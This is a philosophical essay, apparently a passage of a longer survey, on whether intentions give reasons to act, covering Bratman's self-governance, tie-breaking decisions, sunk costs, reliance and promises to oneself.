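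The figures resemble the ones that caused trouble for intentions in Broome's Paris example, so the mistaken decision to go to Paris might now get an extra 2 as well. Bratman deals with a similar problem in his version of Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, where you receive a large reward for deciding now to drink a disgusting toxin later. The reward arrives before the time for drinking and does not depend on whether you drink. If continuing with a plan always counted as governing yourself over time, you might then have a reason to drink the toxin even though drinking it would bring no benefit.

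Bratman answers that the relevant stretch of time includes your later reflections on what you did. You would later be glad you stopped at one glass, but you would regret drinking the toxin. So in drinking it you would not be acting together with your later self, and your concern for self-governance does not support drinking it. The same condition would presumably exclude the trip to Paris, at least if you would look back on it as the result of a miscalculation you had noticed in time. It would also exclude the concert, if the concert-goer would regret going once she had to chair Monday's meeting unprepared.

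This makes the reason to carry out plans quite limited. It applies when you are already engaged in a plan, your standpoint can support continuing, and you would not regret continuing. Even then it may not settle what to do. Sartre's young man has an extra reason to stay with his mother, but if the two values are hard enough to compare, staying may still be neither better nor worse than fighting. On this account, the earlier decision is only part of the reason, and it counts because the person also cares about governing himself over time. This fits Cullity's conclusion that a decision favours an act only where there is some further reason for doing what one decided.

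### Iago

A wicked person may govern himself very well. Iago, the villain of Shakespeare's *Othello*, wants to ruin Othello, works out how to do it, and takes the necessary steps. If everyone has a reason to govern himself, Iago seems to have one too, and we may worry that this reason counts in favour of his plot.

Iago's reason to be coherent at any one moment does not favour continuing his plot, since he could be just as coherent if he gave it up. Bratman might go further and say that self-governance has no value when a person uses it for evil, as some hedonists say that a sadist's pleasure has no value. But then self-governance would give Iago no reason to be coherent, and if he kept neglecting the steps his plot required, we would need another explanation of what was wrong with him.

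The extension over time is more worrying. Suppose Iago feels a moment of pity for Othello and thinks of giving up, but knows he would later despise himself for doing so. Like you at the party, he has an earlier resolution, a passing change of heart, and an expectation of later regret. If he cares about governing himself over time, that concern could support continuing with the plot. Asking whether he would regret continuing does not help, because he is too wicked to regret it.

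Bratman can say that the reasons against destroying an innocent man are vastly stronger than Iago's reason for the plot. That still leaves Iago a small reason for it, which Broome would reject. Bratman might also say that Iago's concern affects only what is rational from Iago's own standpoint and gives him no genuine reason, but he would then have to give up the claim that self-governance provides a reason in every normal case. I find no third answer in the account of later regret, which depends on what a person will think of his conduct, not on whether he will be right.

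### Where the reason to govern oneself comes from

All of this depends on the fourth step of the argument, that people have a reason to govern themselves, which Brunero grants for the sake of argument. In a note to *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman denies that something's value is enough to put rational pressure on a person to make it an end, because there are too many good things and life is too short to pursue them all. This seems to rule out defending the fourth step just by saying that self-governance is valuable, though many readers would agree that it is.

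Bratman calls the aim of governing oneself over time a keystone. According to the summary of his introduction to the 2018 collection, this aim is rationally self-sustaining and holds the norms of planning together in a stable whole, though it is not essential to being an agent. Bratman compares its role to the one P. F. Strawson gave to our concern with other people's good or ill will, which underlies resentment and gratitude. Someone who already cares about governing herself can therefore reflect on her planning and endorse both the planning and her concern for self-governance.

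Millgram doubts that so many people have self-governance as an end. He cites romance novels and thrillers as evidence that a great many would like to be swept away by passion or events. People also have children and take jobs that leave them subject to an employer's whims, although both make it harder to plan their lives. He suspects that self-governance usually matters less to them than convenience. Some of this evidence is weak, since one can enjoy a thriller without wanting to live in one, and having children may be exactly what a person planned. Still, the evidence makes it harder to assume that every planner has self-governance as an end.

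The argument may also fail to persuade Raz and other critics of instrumental rationality. If it says that people should be coherent because they have the end of governing themselves, it relies on the authority of ends, which these critics dispute. Calling coherence a part of self-governance does not solve this problem, because on Millgram's view a part of an end is a kind of means to it. He thinks the argument works better as a claim about what must be in place before we can ask what it is rational for a planner to do. That seems too strong, since we can ask this about the concert-goer, and criticise her, while her plans are still incoherent.

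Millgram's best example is a battalion commander who acts on orders. His superiors decide what he is to do and rightly expect him to plan coherently in doing it. If he intends to take a bridge and neglects a step he knows is necessary, he seems to go wrong in the same way as someone pursuing a project of her own. Bratman could reply that the commander still governs how he carries out the orders. But even if the commander did not care about governing himself and were content to be told what to do in every detail, his failure to take the necessary step would look no less irrational.

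## Intentions as tie-breakers

Sartre's young man could not say whether staying with his mother was better than joining the Free French. Some philosophers who deny that intentions give reasons in general make an exception for cases like his, where a person may choose either option without making a mistake. Since the merits of the options do not settle what to do, the decision may seem to settle it and give the person a reason to follow through.

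### Equal and incommensurable options

Buridan's ass, starving between two piles of hay, faces an exact tie. *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan's Ass* (Ulatowski 2021) describes the problem as one in which an agent can have only one of two things, prefers neither, and would rather have either than nothing. In Bratman's version, Highway 280 and Highway 101 are equally good routes to San Francisco, and he decides to take 280 long before he reaches the junction where he has to turn. The question is whether he then has more reason to take 280 than he had before.

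Other choices resemble this one but are not exact ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives the example of choosing between studying to become a lawyer and studying to become a philosopher, where neither option seems at least as good as the other. Philosophers test for such cases by imagining a small improvement to one option. Suppose a student finds that neither career is better, and then learns that lawyers will earn $500 a year more than she thought.

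1. Law with the extra $500 is better than law without it.
2. If law without the extra money were exactly as good as philosophy, anything better than it would also be better than philosophy.
3. So if the two careers were exactly equal, law with the extra $500 would be better than philosophy.
4. But it isn't. She is as free to choose philosophy as she was before.
5. So the two careers were not exactly equal.

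Neither career was better either, so they are incommensurable. By contrast, if the two roads each take 50 minutes and nothing else matters, saving one minute on Highway 280 makes it the better road.

One might doubt the fourth step because one career may really be better even though the student can't tell which. Similarly, if you can't tell which of two large jars holds more coins, adding a coin to one of them won't help, but one jar may still hold more. Chang, in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, answers a related worry by saying that people can be certain enough for practical purposes that their reasons favour neither option, much as you can be certain enough that you turned off the lights that you don't go back to check. Chang's answer does not prove that any options are incommensurable, but it is hard to believe that every conscientious person who can't rank two careers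 has overlooked something.

Chang uses the words differently. She calls options incommensurable when they cannot be measured on a common scale of units, even if one is clearly better. She calls two options "on a par" when they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equal.

### Decisions that break ties

Thomas Pink, T. M. Scanlon and Joe Mintoff have defended versions of the view that selecting one of several equally choiceworthy options gives a person a reason to do what she selected. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, calls these "selection" accounts and explains that they seem to escape the bootstrapping objection because the new reason only breaks a tie and the person can always revoke her selection.

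In the earlier figures for Broome's trip to Paris, the reasons were 5 for going and 6 against. Since this is not a tie, a mistaken decision to go adds no reason to go, and you still ought to stay at home. Someone who intends to poison his uncle gains no reason to do it either, because the reasons against murder are far stronger.

If an intention only breaks ties, it has some weight when the reasons stand at 5 to 5 and none when they stand at 5 to 5.01, which may seem suspicious. A defender could compare the intention to a casting vote, which the chair of a committee has only when the other votes are tied. But committees adopt that rule because without it they might have no result. A driver who has decided on Highway 280 already has a result, since he will take 280 unless he changes his mind, so he doesn't seem to need a further reason to take it.

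Bratman used a similar example to argue that intentions differ from judgements about what is best. Donald Davidson had treated an intention as an all-out judgement that an act is desirable. As Ulatowski explains, Bratman imagines someone who can stop at one of two equally attractive bookshops but not at both. If the judgement is that stopping at a shop is *at least as* desirable as the alternatives, he judges this of both shops and so intends to stop at both, which he knows he cannot do. If the judgement is that stopping there is *more* desirable, he judges this of neither and so has no intention, even after he has chosen a shop. On Bratman's view, he can settle on one shop without judging it more desirable than the other.

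Ulatowski objects that this avoids the problem instead of solving it, because settling on a shop does not show that it was the correct choice. That seems to ask too much, since neither shop was the correct choice. But it does follow that a person can settle a tie without gaining a reason for the option she settles on, so the fact that intentions are useful for breaking ties is not enough to show that they are reasons.

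Smith asks philosophers only to suspend judgement, but his own intuition is that a decision can break a tie. He imagines someone whose reasons for and against an act are perfectly balanced. She deliberates fairly well, but doesn't notice that they are balanced and decides to do it. It seems to Smith that her decision makes the act what she ought to do, and he asks what would be a better way to break the tie. She could flip a coin or give up on deciding, but he finds it perverse to think that giving up control over one's life is as reasonable as taking control of it by deliberating about how to live. Where the reasons have no determinate weights, he says only that it is not obviously implausible that a decision could resolve the matter, and that anyone who denies this needs an argument.

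Smith admits that he is setting one intuition against another, and says that his opponents are doing the same. But they can share much of his intuition. They can agree that deciding is usually better than flipping a coin, and that a person who decides is in charge of her life in a way that someone who dithers is not. These claims are about how she should break the tie, and they leave open whether the other option would be a mistake once she has broken it.

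### Chang's voluntarist reasons

Chang thinks people can do more than settle on an option. In her example, someone is choosing between careers as a philosopher and as a trapeze artist. He has investigated both, asked people he respects for advice, and become practically certain that the reasons do not favour either. It would be odd for him to pick one as he might pick a can of soup. People in his position often keep deliberating, hoping to find out which career they have most reason to choose, and this seems appropriate. Yet if he is certain that his reasons have run out, going over them again seems pointless.

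Chang explains this by proposing that deliberation has a further stage. *Given* reasons come from facts about what is worth doing, or from a person's desires. When these don't settle the choice, he can create a *voluntarist* reason by willing that some consideration count as a reason for him. This might be the secret delight he would take in wearing sequins, which had not been relevant to the choice, or the thrill of performing, which he had already taken into account. Chang denies that this counts the thrill twice. She thinks one fact can give two reasons if their authority has different sources, just as an apple can exert both a gravitational and an electromagnetic force on the same object.

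On her view, the person wills a *reason* for an option, not just the option itself. She considers an alternative that Raz's work suggests, in which someone choosing between a banana and a pear wills to have the banana. If this gave him most reason to have it, the banana's potassium would count twice, once before he willed it and once after, and it is unclear why the pear's vitamin C should not count twice too. Willing an option also does not always strengthen the case for it. Suppose you must either betray a friend or cause a stranger pain, and the reasons favour neither. Willing that the stranger suffer may make that option worse.

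Brunero groups Chang with Scanlon as someone who lets intentions break ties. This needs some qualification, because Chang (2020), in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, thinks the problems with the idea that intentions generate reasons are insurmountable. Intending to join the circus means being settled on joining it, whereas willing something to be a reason is more like stipulating what a word means. If you stipulate that "vallume" means beautiful hidden light, then that is what it means, and you would be misusing the word if you applied it to a lamp. Similarly, she thinks someone who has committed himself to treating the thrill of performing as a reason can be criticised for neglecting it.

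This is a stronger claim than Piller's, since in his poisoned-drink example, poison already counted against drinking. Chang thinks that reasons of this kind are not really up to us. If you punch someone in the nose, you acquire a reason to make amends, but only because of a principle you did not choose. She holds that promises, on most accounts, work the same way. But with a voluntarist reason, the act of will itself makes the consideration a reason. Piller, unlike Chang, could therefore answer Broome's question about creating a reason out of nothing by pointing to an existing principle.

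Chang replies to the bootstrapping worry by limiting what the will can do. Gerald Cohen had objected to Korsgaard that if reasons come from the will, a Mafioso can will himself a reason to murder his rival. On Chang's view, we can create reasons only when our given reasons have run out, and if those reasons favour one option, nothing we will can make another option as good or better. She counts reasons as having run out when options are incommensurable or when one is better by an indeterminate amount.

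Suppose you receive a holiday bonus and can either give it to Oxfam or buy a new laptop. If giving it away is better by an indeterminate amount, taking a stand in favour of a few extra seconds of computing speed gives you more reason to buy the laptop, but you still ought to give the money to Oxfam. If the two options are incommensurable, the same stand may give you most reason to buy the laptop. A Mafioso who wills a reason to harm his enemy may have slightly more reason to harm him than one who doesn't, but he still has most reason not to.

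Since Chang excludes cases of exact equality, her account does not apply to Buridan's ass or to Bratman's drivers at the junction. She would presumably say that they should just pick. She would presumably say the same about most choices between dinners, because they rarely involve what she calls a person's rational identity, the set of reasons that determine what he has most reason to do. A world-class chef's choice of dinner might be an exception.

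The account avoids the worst forms of bootstrapping, but the second restriction needs more defence than Chang gives it. If two options are very close, any ordinary reason can change which is better, and it is not clear why a reason we have willed can never do so. Chang compares given reasons to a wall we have to walk around, which illustrates the restriction but does not explain why it exists.

The analogy with stipulation is also imperfect. A new word has no meaning until somebody gives it one, whereas the delight of wearing sequins was, by hypothesis, irrelevant to the choice of career, and it is hard to see how taking a stand could make it relevant. Chang points out that people who start with the same given reasons can come to have different ones, as when one takes up train-spotting and the other collects stamps. This is true, but the train-spotter has also acquired knowledge, friends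 and a taste for trains, which seem to explain why she now has more reason to spend Saturday watching trains.

There may be a less ambitious explanation for why people keep deliberating about careers. Someone choosing between philosophy and the circus may linger over the choice because he is about to give up a life he would have liked, not because he expects to find or create another reason for either one. Brunero likewise resists arguments from rational deliberation for letting the will break ties.

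### Melbourne or Tasmania

Cullity agrees that decisions between such options affect our reasons, but he thinks they remove a reason rather than add one. He imagines choosing between holidays in Melbourne and Tasmania, neither of which is better, and deciding on Tasmania. The next day, a friend offers him spare tourist maps. He now seems to have a reason to take a map of Tasmania but not one of Melbourne, although he has not yet booked anything that would be costly to change.

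Before he decides, he has sufficient reason to choose Melbourne and sufficient reason to choose Tasmania. He also has a conclusive reason not to choose both, because going to both would be inconvenient. This last reason remains after he has chosen Tasmania, so Cullity infers that he no longer has sufficient reason to choose Melbourne.

So far the argument is about what to choose, and Cullity needs a further step to reach a conclusion about what to do. He supposes that he will go to Tasmania unless he changes his mind. He also has a conclusive reason not to go to both places, so he no longer has sufficient reason to go to Melbourne, or to take a map of it. If he were not going to carry out his decision, he would, oddly, have sufficient reason to go to Melbourne but not to choose to go there.

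Cullity says that the decision is a second-order reason, a reason why the attractions of Melbourne no longer give him sufficient reason to go there. It is not a reason to go to Tasmania, so the case for going there is no stronger than before. His account fits his view that the reasons for an act are the same as the reasons for deciding on it, since the decision adds nothing to them.

But taking away a reason can have much the same effect as adding one. If he ought to take one of the two holidays, and only Tasmania still has sufficient reason in its favour, then it seems he ought to go to Tasmania. It would be a mistake to switch to Melbourne, even though Melbourne is as attractive as it was yesterday and he would lose nothing by switching.

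The inference is also open to question. It draws a conclusion about one holiday from a reason not to choose both and the fact that the agent has chosen the other. This resembles the detachment Broome rejected, and the agent could equally avoid choosing both by giving up Tasmania. Suppose Melbourne had been much better and he had chosen Tasmania by mistake. He would still have a conclusive reason not to go to both, but it would be strange to conclude that he no longer had sufficient reason to go to Melbourne. Cullity himself says, when discussing means, that "you cannot make the reasons go away just by ignoring them."

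A more modest claim would still explain the maps. As long as he is going to Tasmania, it would be a mistake to go to Melbourne *as well*, so a map of Melbourne is no use to him. He may still be free to change his mind and ask for the other map.

### Abraham and Isaac

If people are always free to change their minds between incommensurable options, they can end up worse off than they needed to be. Broome illustrates this in *Are intentions reasons?* with the biblical story in which God commands Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him there. Broome assumes that obeying God and saving Isaac are incommensurable. Many readers will disagree and think Abraham plainly ought to save his son, but the problem has the same structure in less terrible cases.

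Abraham first has to choose whether to set out. Since obeying and disobeying are incommensurable, he may do either, and he sets out. At the mountain, he can go on or turn back. Turning back is now somewhat worse than staying at home would have been, because the journey has done some harm, for example to Isaac's trust in his father. But the difference is small compared with what is at stake, so turning back is still not worse than sacrificing Isaac. He may therefore turn back, and he does.

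| What Abraham does | Isaac | God's command | Harm from a wasted journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | Lives | Disobeyed | No |
| Sets out and sacrifices Isaac | Dies | Obeyed | No |
| Sets out and turns back | Lives | Disobeyed | Yes |

Setting out and turning back is worse than staying at home, because it has the same results plus some harm. Yet Abraham did this through two choices that were each permissible when he made them. The problem arises only because obeying and disobeying are incommensurable. If they had been exactly equal, even slight harm from the journey would have made turning back worse than going on.

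A trader could exploit someone with a similar pattern of choices. Suppose you have a ticket to Tasmania and may exchange it for one to Melbourne, which is neither better nor worse. You may then pay $20 to exchange the Melbourne ticket for another ticket to Tasmania, because the fee is not enough to make Tasmania the worse option. After these two permissible exchanges, you again have a ticket to Tasmania but $20 less. Philosophers call this a money pump. Chang suggests that once you have picked Melbourne, you arguably have most reason to keep it rather than switch to a slightly worse version of Tasmania, since otherwise you could be exploited in this way.

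If intentions gave reasons when options are incommensurable, Abraham's problem would be easy to solve. His decision to obey would give him a reason to go on, so turning back would be a mistake. Broome rejects this solution because he denies that Abraham can give himself a reason to kill Isaac by deciding to. He appeals instead to what he then called a normative requirement. Abraham's intention requires him to go on unless he repudiates it, and it would be incoherent to turn back while still intending to go on. The requirement gives him no reason to sacrifice Isaac, just as means-end coherence gives the poisoner no reason to buy poison.

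This explains why people do not usually wander back and forth between incommensurable options, but it does not guarantee that Abraham will avoid the worst result. Broome allows him to repudiate his intention and, in a passage Ferrero quotes, says Abraham has no reason not to, because he had no reason to form this particular intention. So Abraham can reconsider at the foot of the mountain, drop his intention and turn back without incoherence.

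Perhaps we should accept that this is not irrational. By the time Abraham reaches the mountain, staying at home is no longer an option, and killing Isaac will not undo the harm the journey has done. Some philosophers conclude more generally that when options seem incomparable, a person may go through a money pump without being any less rational. That is easier to accept for Abraham than for the trader's customer, who could see at the start where the exchanges were leading and could have refused one.

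The example is also a problem for those who think that decisions break ties of this kind. If we grant that the two options are incommensurable, they seem committed to saying that once Abraham has decided to obey, he ought to kill his son, and that he would have had no such obligation had he decided otherwise. They can blame the assumption of incommensurability for how dreadful this sounds, with some justification. But pointing out that a tie-breaking reason can never favour a clearly worse option doesn't help them, because on that assumption killing Isaac was not clearly worse.

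### Changing one's mind at the junction

Ferrero doubts that a selection can bind a person later. Suppose a driver settles on Highway 280 at breakfast but feels like taking 101 as he approaches the junction. He had no reason to choose 280 over 101 in the first place, and he can make a new choice in the same way. Someone who abandons a decision based on the merits of her options has to reject her earlier assessment of them. The driver has nothing to reject, since he still thinks the roads are equally good.

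Selection accounts seemed safe from bootstrapping because they allow a decision to introduce only an arbitrary tie-breaker, which makes no substantial difference to the situation. Ferrero thinks this same feature makes it hard to see why the tie-breaker should still matter hours later. Chang's voluntarist reasons may raise the same question. A person who stipulates what a word means can later stipulate something else, and it is not obvious what would stop him from doing the same with a reason.

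Suppose the driver does reopen the question, considers the traffic, the distance and the scenery, and finds that the roads are still equally good. It would be strange for him to count his having chosen 280 at breakfast as one more point in its favour. A defender of tie-breaking reasons can reply that the driver no longer has the intention once he has reopened the question, so he no longer has the reason. This avoids the strange result, but it means that the reason disappears whenever he asks himself which road to take.

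If the reason persisted, the driver would be in the same position as the law student who thinks of switching to medicine the next morning, and tie-breaking reasons would be open to Brunero's bootstrapping objection. Defenders of such reasons therefore have to accept either that the reason disappears when the driver consults it or that it makes a harmless change of mind a mistake.

Ferrero accepts that coordinating activities over time sometimes requires people to choose in advance. But if the driver has arranged to pick up a friend along 280, the friend gives him a reason to go that way. Ferrero thinks that without such an arrangement, the driver may stay on 280 just because he has a psychological tendency to stick with his choices. This tendency may be sensible, since it saves him from dithering at the junction, but if that is why he stays on 280, his earlier choice is not guiding him as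 a reason would.

Ferrero also objects that selection accounts cover too few decisions, because people often choose an option they think is better than the others. The concert-goer does not face a tie either, since she thinks she has stronger reasons to prepare for Monday's meeting. On a tie-breaking view, her decision to go gives her no reason to book a ticket. Yet when she fails to book, she seems to make the same mistake as someone who chose the concert over an equally good film, still intends to go, and is also too lazy to book.

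## Investments, reliance and promises to oneself

The driver on Highway 280 would have had an ordinary reason to stay on it if he had arranged to pick up a friend along the way. Both sides of the bootstrapping debate accept that decisions often change people's reasons like this, by leading them to do things that are hard to undo.

Cullity gives an example with very low stakes. You are already in the supermarket queue when you notice that the toothpaste in your basket costs 5 cents more than a better brand. At the shelf, you had a decisive reason to choose the better brand, but now it may not be worth going back.

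Suppose the extra quality is worth 10 cents to you, so the other brand is the better buy by 15 cents, and you would pay 50 cents to keep your place in the queue. To check whether your decision matters, we can compare this with a case where your child dropped the tube in the basket and you never decided on it.

| | You are still at the shelf | You are in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| You chose the tube | Swapping gains 15 cents | Swapping loses 35 cents |
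| Your child dropped it in | Swapping gains 15 cents | Swapping loses 35 cents |

The two rows are the same, so your reason to keep the tube depends on where you are standing, not on having chosen it. Cullity calls the decision only an explanatory reason. It explains how you came to be in a situation where other facts favour keeping the tube, but it is not one of those facts. He does not find this very interesting. The toothpaste case is trivial, but the same process can tie people to careers and marriages.

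### The snowball effect

In his 1987 book, Bratman called the larger version of this process the snowball effect. Someone who expects to carry out a decision invests in it and makes other plans that depend on it, and all of this would be hard to undo.

In Broome's example of the mistaken trip to Paris, the reasons were 5 for going and 6 against. Suppose 2 of the 6 against came from the price of the ticket. After deciding to go, you buy a ticket you cannot return or sell, and you lend your flat to a friend for the week, so staying in town would mean paying for a hotel.

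| | For going | Against going | What you ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before you decide | 5 | 6 | Stay at home |
| After you mistakenly decide to go | 5 | 6 | Stay at home |
| After you buy the ticket | 5 | 6 − 2 = 4 | Go |
| After you lend out your flat | 5 + 1 = 6 | 4 | Go |

If you discover your mistake only after buying the ticket, you should go anyway.

Your reasons to go come from the ticket and your friend's stay in your flat, not from the intention itself, so this isn't bootstrapping. It may look like it because a mistaken decision has led to a situation in which you ought to carry it out. But any reason that came from the intention itself would disappear as soon as you gave the intention up, whereas you would still have paid for the ticket and your friend would still be in your flat. You would also have had a cheap way of getting to Paris if an aunt had given you the ticket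 and you had never thought of going.

Some philosophers use such losses to explain why decisions have authority over what people do later. Others appeal to a person's desire to keep a reputation for steadfastness. Ferrero calls these accounts "strategic" and objects that they make deciding too much like the tricks people use to manage their own weaknesses. Such tricks add an incentive unrelated to the act's original merits. Normally, he says, people act directly on their decisions and don't need them to create an incentive. The incentive may also persist after a change of mind, whereas a decision usually has no further authority over someone who no longer thinks the act is advisable.

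This seems right about most decisions. People sometimes book early to make it harder to back out, but the concert-goer is irrational even though she never booked anything.

### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is one that a person cannot recover whatever she does next. To honour a sunk cost is to treat the past expense as a reason to carry on, which is usually a mistake. People can easily confuse this with acting on the good reason that the Paris ticket provides.

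Suppose the concert-goer buys a $60 ticket that she cannot return or sell. An evening at the concert is worth $40 to her, and an evening preparing for Monday's meeting is worth $50. Before she buys the ticket, going would leave her $20 worse off and staying in would leave her $50 better off, so staying in is better by $70. Once she has the ticket, the $60 is gone either way, and staying in is better by only $10. The ticket greatly strengthens the case for going, but she should still stay at home.

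She would be counting the money twice if she thought she had to go to avoid wasting $60. Having already paid makes going cheaper, and she would also be treating the payment as a benefit of going. If she could sell the ticket for the full price, going would again cost her $60 and staying in would again be better by $70.

Her past investment therefore matters only if it affects what will happen from now on. A law student who has finished two years of a three-year degree has one year left instead of three, which is a good reason to continue. The fact that quitting would waste those two years is not a further reason. If she hates leaving things unfinished, she may reasonably consider how miserable she would be if she gave up. But that misery is also in the future, and she might feel it just as strongly if her parents had pushed her into law and she had never decided on it herself.

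### Relying on a plan

Other people's arrangements can also give someone a reason to carry out a plan. Bratman's wife is going to meet his flight, so if he stays in the San Francisco airport bar until midnight, she will waste her evening. This gives him a reason to turn up on time, though the reason would be much weaker if he could warn her before she leaves home.

Suppose a friend tells you that he intends to pick you up from the airport but is not promising. If you turn down another lift because of what he said, you will be stranded if he does not come. He therefore has a reason either to come or to let you know in time. If you were going to take the train anyway, his change of plan does you no harm, and he has no such reason. Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, allows that people may sometimes acquire obligations without choosing to, by encouraging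 strong expectations and leading others to rely on them.

People also rely on their own plans, by arranging other things on the assumption that they will carry them out. Sun gives an example in *The Normative Power of Resolutions* of how this can give you more to lose by changing your mind. You resolve to watch only one episode of a television series tonight and then write, so you set aside less time for writing tomorrow. Had you left tomorrow free, a second episode would only have delayed the work. Now it may mean missing your deadline. But if tomorrow's appointments are cancelled, you can watch the second episode and lose little, even though you made the same resolution.

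Reliance on a plan therefore gives a reason to keep it when that reliance has made keeping the plan better, or dropping it worse, from now on. It gives no reason if everyone can change their arrangements without loss.

A person may have a more general reason to be someone who can rely on herself. Sun draws on the psychiatrist George Ainslie's account of addiction, in which each relapse makes an addict's next resolution less credible and so weakens his reasons to abstain. This harm is real and lies in the future. But one lapse may do little damage, and the concert-goer may not benefit from getting better at carrying out decisions she thinks are wrong.

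### Decisions made together

A group's decision can give its members a reason to act before anyone has relied on it. Suppose the owners of the flats in a building have to replace the roof and disagree about the material. They discuss it properly and vote for slate, though tiles would have been better. They already have a reason to use slate before they have spent any money or called a roofer, since Cullity thinks fairness can make this kind of decision binding even when it is mistaken.

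In the case of the vote, the decision is itself part of the reason to act, together with the fairness of respecting it, whereas the decision about toothpaste only led to a situation that contained new reasons.

It is hard to find anything similar in one person's decisions. The concert-goer did not have to share her decision with anyone who disagreed. Even if we treat her earlier and later selves as neighbours, the procedure was unfair, because Saturday's self decided alone and ignored the interests of the self who has to chair a meeting on Monday.

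The concert-goer can also drop her intention without asking anybody, whereas an owner who prefers tiles has to persuade the others to vote again. Ferrero reports that, for Broome, repudiating an intention takes deliberate thought, but only "for a moment". An intention may have to work like a promise if it is to bind her more firmly than this.

### What a promise does

Promises can create new reasons to act, which intentions cannot do according to the bootstrapping objection. If you promise a friend that you will go to a concert with her, you gain a reason to go, even if it was a mistake to promise. Hume found this power mysterious and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compared it to transubstantiation, because a form of words, together with an intention, is supposed to change what someone owes. Most philosophers now accept that promises have this power but disagree about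 where it comes from.

David Owens explains promising by comparing it with announcing an intention. If your friend says he intends to drive you home, he only tells you what he is likely to do, whereas if he promises, he gives you the authority to require it of him. You may insist on the lift for a good reason or a bad one, and he cannot just decide that the promise no longer matters. You can hold him to it even if you have not relied on it, so the promise does more than protect people who rely on it.

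According to Molina, if you have such a claim to a lift home from your friend, you can demand the lift or release him from giving it. If he fails to drive you, it is appropriate for you to blame him, and only you can forgive him. On a common view of promises, nobody else can release him.

An intention gives nobody a claim of this kind. But people often talk of making promises to themselves, and if the concert-goer could make such a promise, she might have a claim against herself.

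### Letting oneself off

The classic objection to promises to oneself is that they could not bind the person who makes them, because she could release herself whenever she liked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* gives the example of a debt. If you owe a friend $5 for coffee, you have to pay unless she tells you not to bother. If you owed yourself $5, you could tell yourself not to bother, so it is hard to see what it would mean to owe the money.

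Hobbes made the same point about a sovereign who can repeal any law that troubles him, and concluded that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound." Marcus Singer gave the objection its modern form in 1959, and Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, discusses its three premises:

1. If you have a duty to someone, that person has a right against you.
2. Anyone who has a right against you can give it up and release you from the duty.
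3. Nobody can release herself from a duty.

If you had a duty to yourself, the first two premises would imply that you could release yourself from it, which the third rules out. Singer concluded that there are no duties to oneself. He thought that when people say they have promised themselves something, they are only expressing how determined they are. In that case a self-promise is just a firm intention, so it cannot explain why intentions matter.

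The most popular reply, from followers of Kant, is that people cannot waive their duties to themselves. You owe yourself respect, for example, and you cannot cancel this duty by agreeing to be humiliated. This reply does not help much with promises, because the person who receives a promise can normally waive the duty it creates. Muñoz notes that some philosophers who give the reply, including Margaret Paton and Alison Hills, concede that self-promises do not bind.

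Defenders of self-promises usually reject the third premise instead. Rosati (2011), in *The Importance of Self-Promises*, argues that being able to release yourself does not show that you were never bound. If your friend would let you off a promise as soon as you asked, you are still bound until she does. Rosati thinks the same is true when you can release yourself. G. A. Cohen had answered Hobbes in a similar way, by pointing out that the sovereign has to obey the law until he repeals it. Muñoz adds the example of a door that is locked even though it would unlock itself if anyone tried to go through.

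This is a good reply to the claim that self-promises are contradictory. But it will not satisfy anyone who wants self-promises to bind people, because it still lets them get out of the promise.

In *Promises to the Self*, Habib (2009) looks for clearer cases of owing something to oneself. The paymaster of an army battalion has to pay every soldier, including herself, so she owes herself her wages just as she owes the others theirs. In another of Habib's examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sales manager promises her team, herself included, that next week's top seller will get $100. If she sells the most, she seems to owe herself $100.

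The examples make it harder to dismiss the idea of owing oneself something as nonsense. They do not quite show that a private promise can bind, because in both cases the duty comes from outside the person. The army requires the paymaster to pay every soldier, and the manager made her promise to other people as well.

Habib also mentions priests, who have duties that nobody else has but may leave the priesthood if they wish. Molina argues that obligations like this, which the person bound by them can end, are quite common. Someone who joins a political party agrees not to plot with its opponents, and the other members can blame her if she does. But she can end the obligation by telling the party that she is leaving. Molina calls such arrangements commitments, and says that either side can end them.

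If Molina is right, Singer's third premise is false even for duties to other people. But the party member has to tell the party that she is leaving, and until then she is answerable to people who may be watching her. Someone who has promised only herself has nobody to notify, and nobody else can complain.

### Release and breach

Rosati thinks the real difficulty is explaining how releasing oneself from a promise differs from breaking it. Suppose a man promises himself to give up drinking, and a month later he pours himself a whisky. If pouring the whisky counts as releasing himself from the promise, he has not broken it, and nobody could ever break a promise to herself. Yet the drinker in Habib's example, who goes back on a pledge of sobriety, does seem to break one. Rosati believes the distinction can be drawn.

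One way to draw the distinction is to say that not every change of heart counts as a release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from Janis Schaab, who promises himself to save money for a laptop and then gets a pay rise that lets him buy it immediately. It seems fine for him to release himself now, though it might not have been before the rise. Thomas Hill similarly thinks that unexpected information can justify release. The drinker has no new information, though he may have a new desire for whisky.

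Yuliya Kanygina proposes a more general condition, that you release yourself from a duty only if you endorse the release on reflection. Similarly, your consent to an operation counts only if you understand what you are agreeing to and are not confused or under pressure. Schaab's *Binding Oneself* describes Kanygina's example of a medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado. A leading scientist takes the same drug after carefully deciding that the possible discovery is worth the risk to her health. On Kanygina's view, only the scientist has released herself from her duty not to harm herself.

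Schaab suggests that people owe some duties to themselves in a particular role. If he owes it to himself as a philosopher to work on a paper, he cannot let himself off just because he feels like playing video games, since that desire does not belong to the role. He could presumably let himself off if he decided the paper was not worth writing. This suggestion is less convincing than Kanygina's condition, because philosophers do not usually have to consult themselves in that role before taking an evening off.

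Paul Schofield avoids the problem by saying that people owe duties to their future selves. A smoker cannot release herself from her duty not to give herself lung cancer, because the person entitled to release her is the one she will be in thirty years. Muñoz objects that this would make it wrong to have a crooked wisdom tooth removed, since the patient cannot yet get permission from the self who will sit in the dentist's chair. Schofield can answer that we owe our future selves less than we owe other people. But his view also fits promises to oneself awkwardly, because the present self makes the promise and wants to hold herself to it.

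Dannenberg (2015), in *Promising Ourselves, Promising Others*, gives a more attractive account of why people make promises to themselves. He borrows Nietzsche's idea of a "memory of the will" and suggests that a self-promise is a way to preserve and protect what one values. A person can make one without mistrusting herself. He also argues that anyone who sincerely promises something to another person must make a promise to herself too, so self-promises are not just a strange imitation of ordinary ones.

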